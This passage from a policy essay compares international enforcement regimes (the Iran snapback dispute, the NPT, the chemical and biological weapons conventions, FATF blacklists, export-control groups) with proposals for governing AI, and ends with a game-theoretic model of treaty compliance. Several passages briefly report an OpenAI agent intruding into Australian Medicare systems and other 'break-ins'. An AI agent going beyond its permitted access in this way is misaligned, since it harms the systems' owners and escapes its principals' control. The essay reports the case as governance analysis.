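The Iran deal that the Council endorsed in 2015 deliberately used this difference between measures that need a vote to continue and measures that need a vote to end. An exiled opposition group had revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, and the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and began imposing sanctions that December, in resolution 1737. Russia and China voted for each round of sanctions through 2010. Iran kept enriching, but the UN sanctions and much heavier American and European ones helped persuade it to negotiate.

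In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and admit more inspectors. The other parties were the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. In resolution 2231 the Council unanimously endorsed the deal and provided for the end of its earlier sanctions. Some negotiators worried about what would happen if Iran cheated, because Russia or China could veto any new sanctions. Just Security, an American online law journal, explains that the snapback clause gave them a "veto-proof path" until October 2025. It works as follows:

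1. A country in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the resolution passes, the sanctions stay lifted.
4. If it fails, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

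If the United States believed that Iran was cheating and Russia disagreed, the United States would normally need a resolution to restore the sanctions, and Russia could veto it. The snapback clause reversed this by requiring a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which the United States could veto. Sievers and Daws pointed out in a 2020 note on their Council procedure website that the sanctions would also return if the resolution got fewer than nine votes, so the elected members mattered too.

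The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and from 2019 Iran broke the deal's limits one after another. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback. In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2020), it claimed that resolution 2231 gave it a "fixed right" to do so. Almost all the other members replied that a country that had left the deal could not use the clause, and the Council did not act on the American notice.

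France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still in the deal, sent their own notice on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the clause was due to expire. South Korea, which held the presidency, put forward the required resolution on 19 September. According to the UN, four members voted for it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay got the same four votes. Neither resolution came close to the nine votes it needed, so the Western permanent members did not need their vetoes. The sanctions returned that weekend.

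### The dispute over the restored sanctions

China, Iran and Russia deny that this happened. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025), they told the UN that the notice was invalid and that resolution 2231 had expired, ending the Council's consideration of the issue. They argued that the three European governments had themselves stopped honouring the deal and had skipped its dispute procedure. Under that procedure, a complaint goes to a commission of the parties, and then to foreign ministers and an advisory board, before anyone notifies the Council.

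The text of the resolution favours the Europeans. A participant can start the 30 days just by notifying the Council of an issue it "believes" is significant non-performance. The resolution encourages the parties to use the deal's own procedure for settling disputes, but doesn't require them to do so before notifying the Council. The argument about procedure still has some force, because the deal is annexed to the resolution. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, notes that the Europeans had once used the same argument against Iran, when it cut back its commitments in response to the American withdrawal. The Europeans started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but never completed it. No court has ruled on the question. The UN Secretariat's website lists the sanctions as restored, and Russia has asked it to remove the notice.

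Whichever side is right, two permanent members, China and Russia, are not applying the sanctions, and they can also stop the Council from supervising everyone else because the sanctions committee decides by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee had held no meetings after nine months, and China and Russia had blocked an American update to its sanctions list and the appointment of eight experts. The committee did let through 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, but each time China and Russia noted that they did not recognise the committee. The dispute also affected work unrelated to Iran, because it kept the Council from agreeing on who would chair its other committees in 2026.

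On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the expert panel's mandate by a year. Eleven members voted for the resolution. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that the American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, accused the two countries of trying "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". Two weeks later, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions.

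The snapback clause could therefore restore the sanctions over Russian and Chinese opposition. But RUSI's *Snapback* points out that their practical effect was always going to be limited, because fear of American penalties had already kept most businesses out of Iran.

Inspectors have meanwhile lost track of Iran's uranium. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb, though Iran would probably enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

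The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting another war. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April but have not reached a settlement. At a Security Council meeting in October, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, asked for immediate access to Iran's nuclear material (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Late in November, Iran, Russia and China told the Board that full inspections depended on an end to attacks and threats (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). The United States and its European allies replied that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station (The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*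 (2026)).

On 2 December Iran wrote to the UN again, insisting that resolution 2231 had expired (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026)). Bombing had also ended inspections in Iraq in 1998. Governments that use force because the Council's methods seem too weak may damage buildings, but they can also lose inspections, their best source of information about what is left.

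### What the nuclear record supports

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

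India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the Council called on Israel to put its own nuclear sites under safeguards. In 1998 it condemned Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests and called on both countries to stop their weapons programmes. All three countries kept their weapons, and the Council did not impose sanctions on any of them.

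It is hard to say how much credit the NPT deserves for the good result. Many countries that joined it had no plans for a bomb, and the treaty gave them a way to prove this to suspicious neighbours. It also gave suppliers a common condition for selling reactors. But it didn't stop members that wanted a bomb from trying to get one. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 and worked towards a weapon anyway. South Korea had a secret programme in the same decade. Both depended on the United States for defence and gave way when it pressed them. West Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb because the United States protected them. Export controls slowed other countries, particularly after exporters tightened them in response to India's first test in 1974.

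The treaty and its inspectors probably made it much easier to notice when a government changed its mind. The United States then applied most of the pressure that stopped unwilling governments. The Security Council's record depends heavily on whether its permanent members agreed.

| Case | Were the permanent members agreed? | What the Council did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Largely | Ordered inspections and kept a trade ban | Iraq lost its nuclear programme |
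| Iraq, 2003 | No | Did not authorise war | The United States and Britain invaded anyway |
| North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | No | Called on it to stay in the treaty in 1993, but adopted nothing in 2003 | It left the treaty |
| North Korea, 2006–2017 | Yes | Tightened sanctions repeatedly | It carried out six nuclear tests |
| North Korea, since 2022 | No | Imposed no new sanctions and lost its expert panel | It kept its weapons |
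| Syria, 2011 | No | Nothing | It faced no UN penalty |
| Iran, 2006–2015 | Yes | Imposed sanctions | It accepted limits in 2015 |
| Iran, since 2025 | No | Restored sanctions that it cannot supervise | Inspectors cannot reach the main sites |

Agreement among the permanent members was not always enough to stop a nuclear programme, as in North Korea's case. But in these cases, the Council never stopped one while a permanent member was protecting the government responsible.

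The NPT's members hold a conference every few years to review how the treaty is working. The one in New York in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed statement. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to replace New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. The NPT remains in force without a statement, but other countries have good reason to ask whether the nuclear powers are keeping their commitment to pursue disarmament.

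### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear safeguards depend on a scarce material. A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, both are difficult to make, and removing any from a store reduces the amount left there. An AI model is a file, and stealing a copy leaves the original in place, so inspectors could not detect the theft by counting models.

People who favor the nuclear comparison therefore usually want to count chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Each nuclear-related product under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This concentration makes it easier to limit how many countries can train frontier models. It helps less once a model exists,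 because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

A limit on compute would also go out of date, because developers keep finding methods that need less compute to reach a given level of ability. The amount of uranium a bomb needs changes little because it depends on physics. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a worldwide way to halt dangerous training, and suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit. In an international body, a government might block a revision that hurt its own companies, much as members of the 1540 committee block proposals they dislike.

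Large data centres are at least as easy to find as nuclear plants. Belfield expects that by 2030 the biggest training run could use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Iran hid an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, but a building that needed that much power would be hard to hide. Finding out what the building is doing is much harder. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can wipe a surface and learn from the particles how far the operators have enriched uranium. But in a data centre, the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve millions of ordinary customers, and the two may look alike from outside. Researchers have proposed sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, which could answer in time only if they weren't busy with an undeclared job. Spreading training over many smaller sites would weaken all of these methods.

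Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments ran most of the early nuclear programmes. Chesterman notes that in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford researchers tracked. Private ownership doesn't rule out international inspection. The IAEA has long inspected reactors owned by private power companies, because their governments agreed to safeguards and made the companies cooperate. A company is also easier to punish than a state, since a court can fine it and customers can leave. However, the government concerned may not want to make its companies cooperate.

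The biggest difference between the nuclear rules and rules for AI is who would have to obey them. The NPT let the permanent members keep their weapons and placed the main restrictions on everyone else, which gave all five a reason to enforce it. A similar treaty for AI would let the United States and China keep building frontier models and stop other countries from starting. It might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it would do nothing about loss of control in the laboratories where that is most likely to happen first. India refused to join the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and many countries would object to such an AI treaty for the same reason. If the rules also bound the United States and China, the Council would have to enforce them against its own permanent members, which it did not do in any of the nuclear cases.

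A snapback clause could avoid part of this problem. Suppose a treaty gave AI companies from every member state access to the others' markets, and a serious complaint ended that access unless the Council voted to continue it. The United States could not then use its veto to protect a company. But it would have to accept the clause in advance, as Russia and China did for Iran in 2015, and American companies would have far more to lose than Russian and Chinese companies did then. The dispute over Iran suggests that a government on the losing side may also deny that the clause took effect.

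An AI version of the IAEA's Board might have been more useful to Australia in the Medicare case. A majority could have found that OpenAI broke a reporting rule, and the United States could not have vetoed the finding. But inspectors who counted chips would have had trouble noticing the intrusion, because OpenAI was using its own computers for an ordinary research task and the chip accounts would have balanced.

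The intrusion was closer to an accident at a declared plant than to a secret weapons programme, and nuclear law has separate rules for accidents. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told no other government until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. A treaty that came into force by that October requires states to notify affected countries of such accidents "forthwith", even if the plant is privately run. All five permanent members have joined it, although it provides for no inspectors or penalties. The accident that led to the treaty was far worse than the Medicare intrusion, but the treaty shows that the permanent members can accept a binding duty to warn other countries, which is most of what the 72-hour rule would require of them.

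## Chemical and biological weapons treaties, export-control groups and financial standards compared

Like the treaty on nuclear accidents, the treaty against biological weapons binds its members but creates no body to check that they comply. The treaty against chemical weapons has inspectors, and a few groups of governments have used non-binding rules to change other countries' laws and exports. Comparing their records helps show how much legal force adds to enforcement, and what can replace it.

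### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and almost every country has joined it. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not create an inspectorate. A government that suspects another of breaking the ban can ask for a meeting of the members under Article V. It can also complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and the Council may then investigate.

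The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, along with the United States and the United Kingdom, and it secretly broke the treaty from the beginning. Its weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was hidden inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but never lodged a complaint with the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but the Soviet government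 had never been penalised for it.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and that they would learn honest companies' trade secrets. AI companies could object to inspections of their models on much the same grounds. The American argument has some merit, but the protocol's supporters wanted to make cheating riskier and had not promised to catch every case. Since 2001, a government with a secret programme has mainly risked exposure by spies and defectors.

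Nobody used Article VI until 2022. Russia claimed that laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological work with American support, and called an Article V meeting that September. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) explains that the members could not agree on whether the allegations had merit. Russia then asked the Council to set up a commission of all fifteen of its members to investigate. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) notes that this would have been the first investigation of its kind.

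On 2 November only China voted with Russia. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the ten elected members abstained, so the draft received two of the nine votes it needed. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Council members did not find Russia's evidence convincing. They were probably right to reject the complaint, but the procedure would have worked no better for a sound one. The accuser and one of the accused both voted, although the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement. The members also had no independent findings to consult. Even if stronger evidence had won Russia nine votes, the United States could have vetoed the investigation.

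### Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. By July 2023 they had destroyed all the weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Russia and the United States had owned most of them, and both missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012 by years without penalty. Each owner must pay for destroying its own weapons and for the inspections, though other governments gave Russia a lot of help.

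The Chemical Weapons Convention had an easier start than most treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, because neither saw much military use for them. Private companies also had a reason to cooperate, since the treaty restricts chemical trade with countries that stay outside it. American chemical firms supported ratification partly for this reason. OPCW inspectors visit commercial plants that handle certain chemicals, which is closer to inspecting an AI company than anything in the Biological Weapons Convention.

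The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused government may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. That government can protect some secrets inside the site, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. No government has requested a challenge inspection. A government that demanded one would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and it could expect a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return.

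### Syria

In August 2013 a suspected sarin attack on a Damascus suburb killed more than 1,000 people. Under American and Russian pressure, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its arsenal, which averted Western military strikes, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which made the disarmament plan binding on Syria. The Council decided that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply, but imposing them would require another resolution.

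Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships took most of them out of the country during a civil war, and the United States neutralised the most dangerous ones aboard a converted cargo ship. Foreign governments paid most of the cost.

The attacks continued anyway. In 2015 the Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible, and the team concluded that Syrian government forces had used chlorine and sarin. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That autumn Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team closed, much as the North Korea panel did seven years later.

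Other governments then moved the job to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 the convention's members voted to let it name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Its investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on one village in 2017. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Russia and China voted against the suspension.

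No member had lost its vote before, but the loss is unlikely to have troubled Bashar al-Assad, who had already ignored American air strikes in 2017 and American, British and French ones in 2018. Inspectors gained proper access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. His government had declared weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW now has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to AP (2026).

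Syria's new government has let inspectors establish a permanent presence. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other countries co-sponsored (Abdulghany (2026), *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). The suspension was originally meant to last until Syria completed a list of required measures (OPCW (2025), *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*). Syria's foreign minister acknowledged in October that the full scope of the old programme was still unclear (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Still, it made sense to reward a government for opening its sites. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had hidden, the first such destruction on Syrian soil since 2014.

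Inspectors dealt well with the chemical weapons Syria declared, and a majority vote could establish who was to blame for the attacks. But while Russia protected Assad, neither could make him give up the weapons he had hidden.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) was not created by a treaty and cannot punish anyone, yet nearly every country has rewritten its laws to meet the FATF's standards. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. It has about forty members, and most other countries have committed to the same standards through regional bodies.

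FATF's standards are fairly specific. One requires banks to identify their customers and scrutinize the risky ones more closely. Officials from other countries grade each country's laws and assess how well those laws work in practice. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing. FATF gives it some time to improve and names it publicly if it does not improve enough.

Most of these countries go on the "grey list", which is for governments that have promised to fix the problems. FATF asks other countries only to take the listing into account when they assess risk. A "black list" covers the worst cases, and FATF has asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

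Once a country is listed, a bank in New York may delay payments to and from it, charge more for them or stop dealing with its banks altogether. The New York bank does this because its own regulator can fine it for letting dirty money through. Such fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, and Standard Chartered, a British bank, has paid $1.1 billion for money-laundering and sanctions breaches. FATF's standards are soft law between states, but they work through banking rules that are binding inside each country.

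### Whether the lists work

Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote *The Bankers' Blacklist* about the lists, studied how quickly countries passed strong laws against terrorist financing after the current listing system began in February 2010. In 2009, about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed had such a law, and none of the countries it later listed did. Five years after listing, almost all listed countries had one, while an unlisted country had about a 25% chance of having one over the same period. Overall, she found that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. The number of countries with strong laws rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 about six years later.

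These numbers look even better when compared with the results of resolution 1373, which in 2001 ordered every state to criminalise terrorist financing. Many governments passed laws in response, but Morse found that the early ones had big gaps. After eight years of a binding duty under Chapter VII, only about 20 countries had a strong law. The resolution may have made FATF's task easier, since governments already had to do what FATF was asking. But most of the improvement came after FATF began grading the laws and publishing the names of countries that fell short.

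FATF tells each listed country what it must fix, often including a weak law on terrorist financing, so a government may have to pass such a law to leave the list. The eightfold difference shows that governments badly wanted to get off the list, but it doesn't show why.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that governments feared how banks would react if the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) listed their countries. She found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and cross-border bank lending fell by roughly 14%. In the Philippines, for example, lending fell sharply once FATF threatened to move the country to a worse list, and remittance companies lobbied for reform.

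Other researchers doubt that the lists do this much damage. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, found no support for the market explanation. In later work they showed that gaps in the data had reduced Morse's lending analysis from 47 listed countries to ten. When they included the rest, the drop in lending shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant. They think banks rely less on FATF than people assume, because banks have many other lists and can buy detailed information about individual clients. They also think governments comply because they expect to be punished by markets, even though this mostly doesn't happen.

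The newest study, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), again finds real costs. It looks for sudden changes around the dates when FATF publishes its grey list, and compares money flows over longer periods while controlling for many other economic conditions. Flows into a grey-listed country fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of its quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies. Only 40% to 70% of the loss came back after the country left the list. The study uses better timing than earlier work, so listing probably does cost poorer countries money. Even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, the fear of being listed still changed laws.

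It is much less certain that the laws have reduced crime. Morse reports that countries with strong laws later have fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks, but she does not claim that the laws caused this. Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder.

Morse cites an estimate that compliance costs financial institutions more than $30 billion in the United States and Canada alone. It also hurts people in poor countries. Caribbean islands that once had four or five international banks may now have only one, and for a while no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. In its June 2026 lists, FATF (2026) asked governments to keep humanitarian aid and money sent home by migrants flowing. But banks avoid trouble by dropping small, risky countries, and FATF has no authority to make them return.

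### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its exception for India

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They agree on guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export licences. Under guidelines in place since 1992, members should not sell reactors or fuel to a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status unless it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear sites.

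Export-control groups work mainly because few countries can make the goods they control. A supplier that turns down a sale loses money, and it is more willing to refuse if its competitors have promised not to take the order. Members therefore tell each other about the exports they refuse. Companies lose sales, and governments pay for the licensing officials and customs checks.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot punish its members. Russia supplied fuel for an Indian power station in 2001 although nearly all the other members objected. China joined in 2004 and later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an older deal covered them. The group penalized neither country.

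In September 2008 the members exempted India from the condition on safeguards. India was still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States wanted it as a partner and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. India promised to put its civilian reactors under safeguards and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms, then gave way under heavy American pressure. The group, which had been created because of India, made its largest exception for India at the request of its most powerful member. The exception may have been good policy, since it brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also showed other governments that the rule depended on their political ties.

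### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons within about a year, probably much faster than negotiators could have agreed on rules for counting them.

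Both governments wanted to withdraw these weapons anyway. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, and Washington feared that small, portable weapons would go missing as the Soviet Union fell apart. Each country paid for its own withdrawals, and the US Congress soon provided money to help secure Soviet warheads. Because the pledges included no inspections, nobody outside Russia knows how fully it kept them. American officials have since accused Russia of falling short, and there is no agreed procedure for settling the question.

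### When rules without legal force held

| Arrangement | Who detected breaches? | Who judged them? | What did a breach cost? | Who paid for enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (binding) | Defectors and foreign intelligence | The Security Council, in theory | Nothing, for the Soviet Union | Nobody had to |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (binding) | OPCW inspectors and investigators | The OPCW's members, by vote | Syria lost its vote for five years | Members' dues, owners of weapons and, in Syria, foreign donors |
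| Financial Action Task Force (not binding) | Reviewers from other countries | FATF's members | Dearer and slower banking, though researchers dispute how much | Banks and their customers, many of them poor |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (not binding) | Other suppliers and their intelligence services | Nobody formally | Buyers lost supplies; suppliers that broke the guidelines lost little | Exporters, in lost sales |
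| Withdrawals of 1991 (not binding) | Intelligence services | Each government for itself | The other side might have stopped too | Each government, with American help for Moscow |

The non-binding rules worked well where the strongest governments already wanted the result. In 1991 that was enough, because neither side had much reason to cheat. The suppliers also needed the goods to come from few countries, since one willing seller outside the group could have sold what the members withheld. FATF could not count on either advantage in the countries it graded, many of which saw little benefit in strict rules. It relied on a market those countries could not do without and on banks that had their own reasons to avoid risk.

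All of this favours powerful countries. FATF has never listed a G7 country. Morse found that Germany and Brazil, which were unlisted, adopted comprehensive laws on terrorist financing more slowly than some listed countries. By a recent count in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, FATF had listed 87 countries over the years, and only three of those on the list at the time were in the Global North. A small country like Fiji may have little financial crime but must still pass the laws.

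The objection is mostly fair, although FATF has listed some of its own members and once threatened to suspend Turkey. But a binding treaty would not necessarily be fairer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding and openly favours the five permanent members. Powerful countries tend to get good terms in both kinds of arrangement. A treaty's text is, however, hard to change to suit a friendly country, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group rewrote its rule for India in a few weeks of meetings.

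### Which of these conditions AI meets

AI chips come from very few suppliers, so controls on chip exports can work much like the nuclear suppliers' guidelines. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also require companies that sell computing power to check who is buying it, much as banks must under know-your-customer rules. These checks could expose a secret project to train a dangerous model, but, like counting chips, they would have missed the Medicare intrusion. They would also do little about models that anyone can download, because the number of possible suppliers is unlimited.

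AI developers also depend on markets, but they do not yet face a market penalty like the one banks impose on a listed country. If a group of governments adopted the 72-hour rule as a standard, reviewed each other's laws and published a list of countries that did not make their companies follow it, the United States would fail the review today. But a hospital in Melbourne that uses ChatGPT would have no reason to care, because no regulator would fine it for buying from a company in a listed country. Australia could give it one, without American consent, by telling its own agencies to buy AI only from developers that meet the standard and asking insurers to charge other developers more.

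The interests of the strongest governments are the hardest condition to meet. Simon Cleobury, a disarmament specialist writing for the Singapore research school RSIS in 2023, counts the major military powers' dislike of limits on their weapons among the biggest barriers to AI arms control, along with verification and the role of private companies. He suggests starting with something like the pledges of 1991. Each permanent member of the Security Council would promise never to use AI in the command and control of its nuclear weapons. The Council would then endorse the promises in a resolution, as it did in 1995 when the five gave assurances about not using nuclear weapons against countries without them. He accepts that such promises are hard to verify and easy to revoke. They might still hold for a while, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

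A pledge of this kind is less promising for OpenAI's break-ins, because the United States and China may both want to hear about foreign agents in their own systems, but each has reasons to keep quiet about what its companies' agents do elsewhere. A right to demand inspections would have helped Australia more. Under a rule like the one for chemical weapons, Australia could have had inspectors examining OpenAI's logs within days of learning about the intrusion, and the United States would have needed a three-quarters majority to stop them. But Australia would have had to decide whether an intrusion involving health statistics was serious enough to make the first such demand by any country, and to make it against its closest ally.

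## What models and statistical studies say about compliance

Arms control and banking rules worked best when governments expected others to detect and punish breaches. Game theorists have expressed this as a formula for how likely detection must be, and how severe the consequences, to deter a government tempted to cheat. Political scientists have also measured what past treaties achieved, with discouraging results for most kinds.

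### A repeated game between two rivals

Suppose two rival governments agree to limit how far their companies push frontier AI, and no court or outside body can make them comply. Every year each government either complies or secretly cheats. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dai, in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, notes that this one model has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. It needs five numbers:

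- T is what a government gets in a year when it cheats and its rival complies.
- R is what each government gets in a year when both comply.
- P is what each gets in a year when neither complies.
- d is how much a government values next year compared with this year. If d is 0.8, a gain next year is worth 80% of the same gain now.
- q is the chance that the rival detects cheating in the year it happens.

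Each government is tempted to cheat because the payoff from cheating while the other complies (T) is larger than the payoff when both comply (R). The agreement is still worth having because R is larger than the payoff when neither complies (P). If a government detects cheating, it stops complying for good, and both get P every year from then on.

A government that always complies gets R this year, d times R next year, and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). A government that cheats for one year gets T at once. With probability q its rival notices, and the future is then worth P/(1−d). Otherwise cooperation continues and the future is worth R/(1−d). Both futures start a year later, so they count for only d times as much. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

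R/(1−d) ≥ T + d·[q·P + (1−q)·R]/(1−d)

which simplifies to

d·q·(R−P) ≥ (1−d)·(T−R).

The left side is the expected loss from getting caught, and the right side is the immediate gain from cheating. Checking a single year is enough, because if cheating for one year brings no net gain, cheating for longer doesn't either.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8, the left side is 1.6q and the right side is 0.4, so q must be at least 0.25. With these values, two rivals can keep this agreement without an outside enforcer even if they detect only a quarter of cheating.

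If a year of secret work would bring a much bigger advantage, so that T is 15, the right side rises to 2.4, but the left side can't exceed 1.6 even if the rival is certain to notice. Better inspectors therefore would not save this agreement, but a penalty could. If q is 0.5 and a caught government loses a further 4 every year, its P falls from 1 to −3 and both sides of the formula equal 2.4, which is just enough to sustain compliance.

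| T | Chance of detection | Extra yearly penalty | Value of complying | Value of cheating for a year | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | None | 15 | 16.2 | No |
| 5 | 25% | None | 15 | 15 | Just |
| 15 | 50% | None | 15 | 23 | No |
| 15 | 100% | None | 15 | 19 | No |
| 15 | 50% | 4 | 15 | 15 | Just |

Losing chip supplies or access to markets would deter cheating as well as a Security Council penalty, provided the government expected the loss to last. The penalty in the example is barely enough to deter cheating, so a government would cheat if it expected friendly governments to stop applying the penalty after a few years, as Russia did with the sanctions on North Korea.

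Patience can also keep parties compliant without a penalty. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), a paper on contracts between AI agents, shows that if detection is certain, sufficient patience can always lead both sides to keep their contract. In the example with T = 15, this takes a patience level d of about 0.86. A government facing an election in a year may well be less patient than that.

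### What the simple model leaves out

The threat to end cooperation works best between two parties. If one of 190 members breaks a treaty, the others are unlikely to abandon it, since that would hurt every member that complied. They need a penalty aimed only at the violator, but each would rather let another member take on the burden of imposing it.

Governments also misread each other. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a government wrongly concludes its rival has cheated and ends the agreement. The agreement would then last twenty years on average, even if nobody ever cheated. Governments would also gain less from keeping it, so in the example with T = 5, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 25% to 35%. This is a serious problem for AI because agents can do things that no government ordered. If OpenAI's agent had got into a Chinese ministry's website in June,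 the Chinese government might have mistaken the intrusion for American espionage.

The model also assumes that the game continues. A country that secretly built a far more capable AI system might get so far ahead that its rival could no longer punish it. The future loss on the left side of the formula would then disappear, however good the inspectors were.

### Models of an AI race

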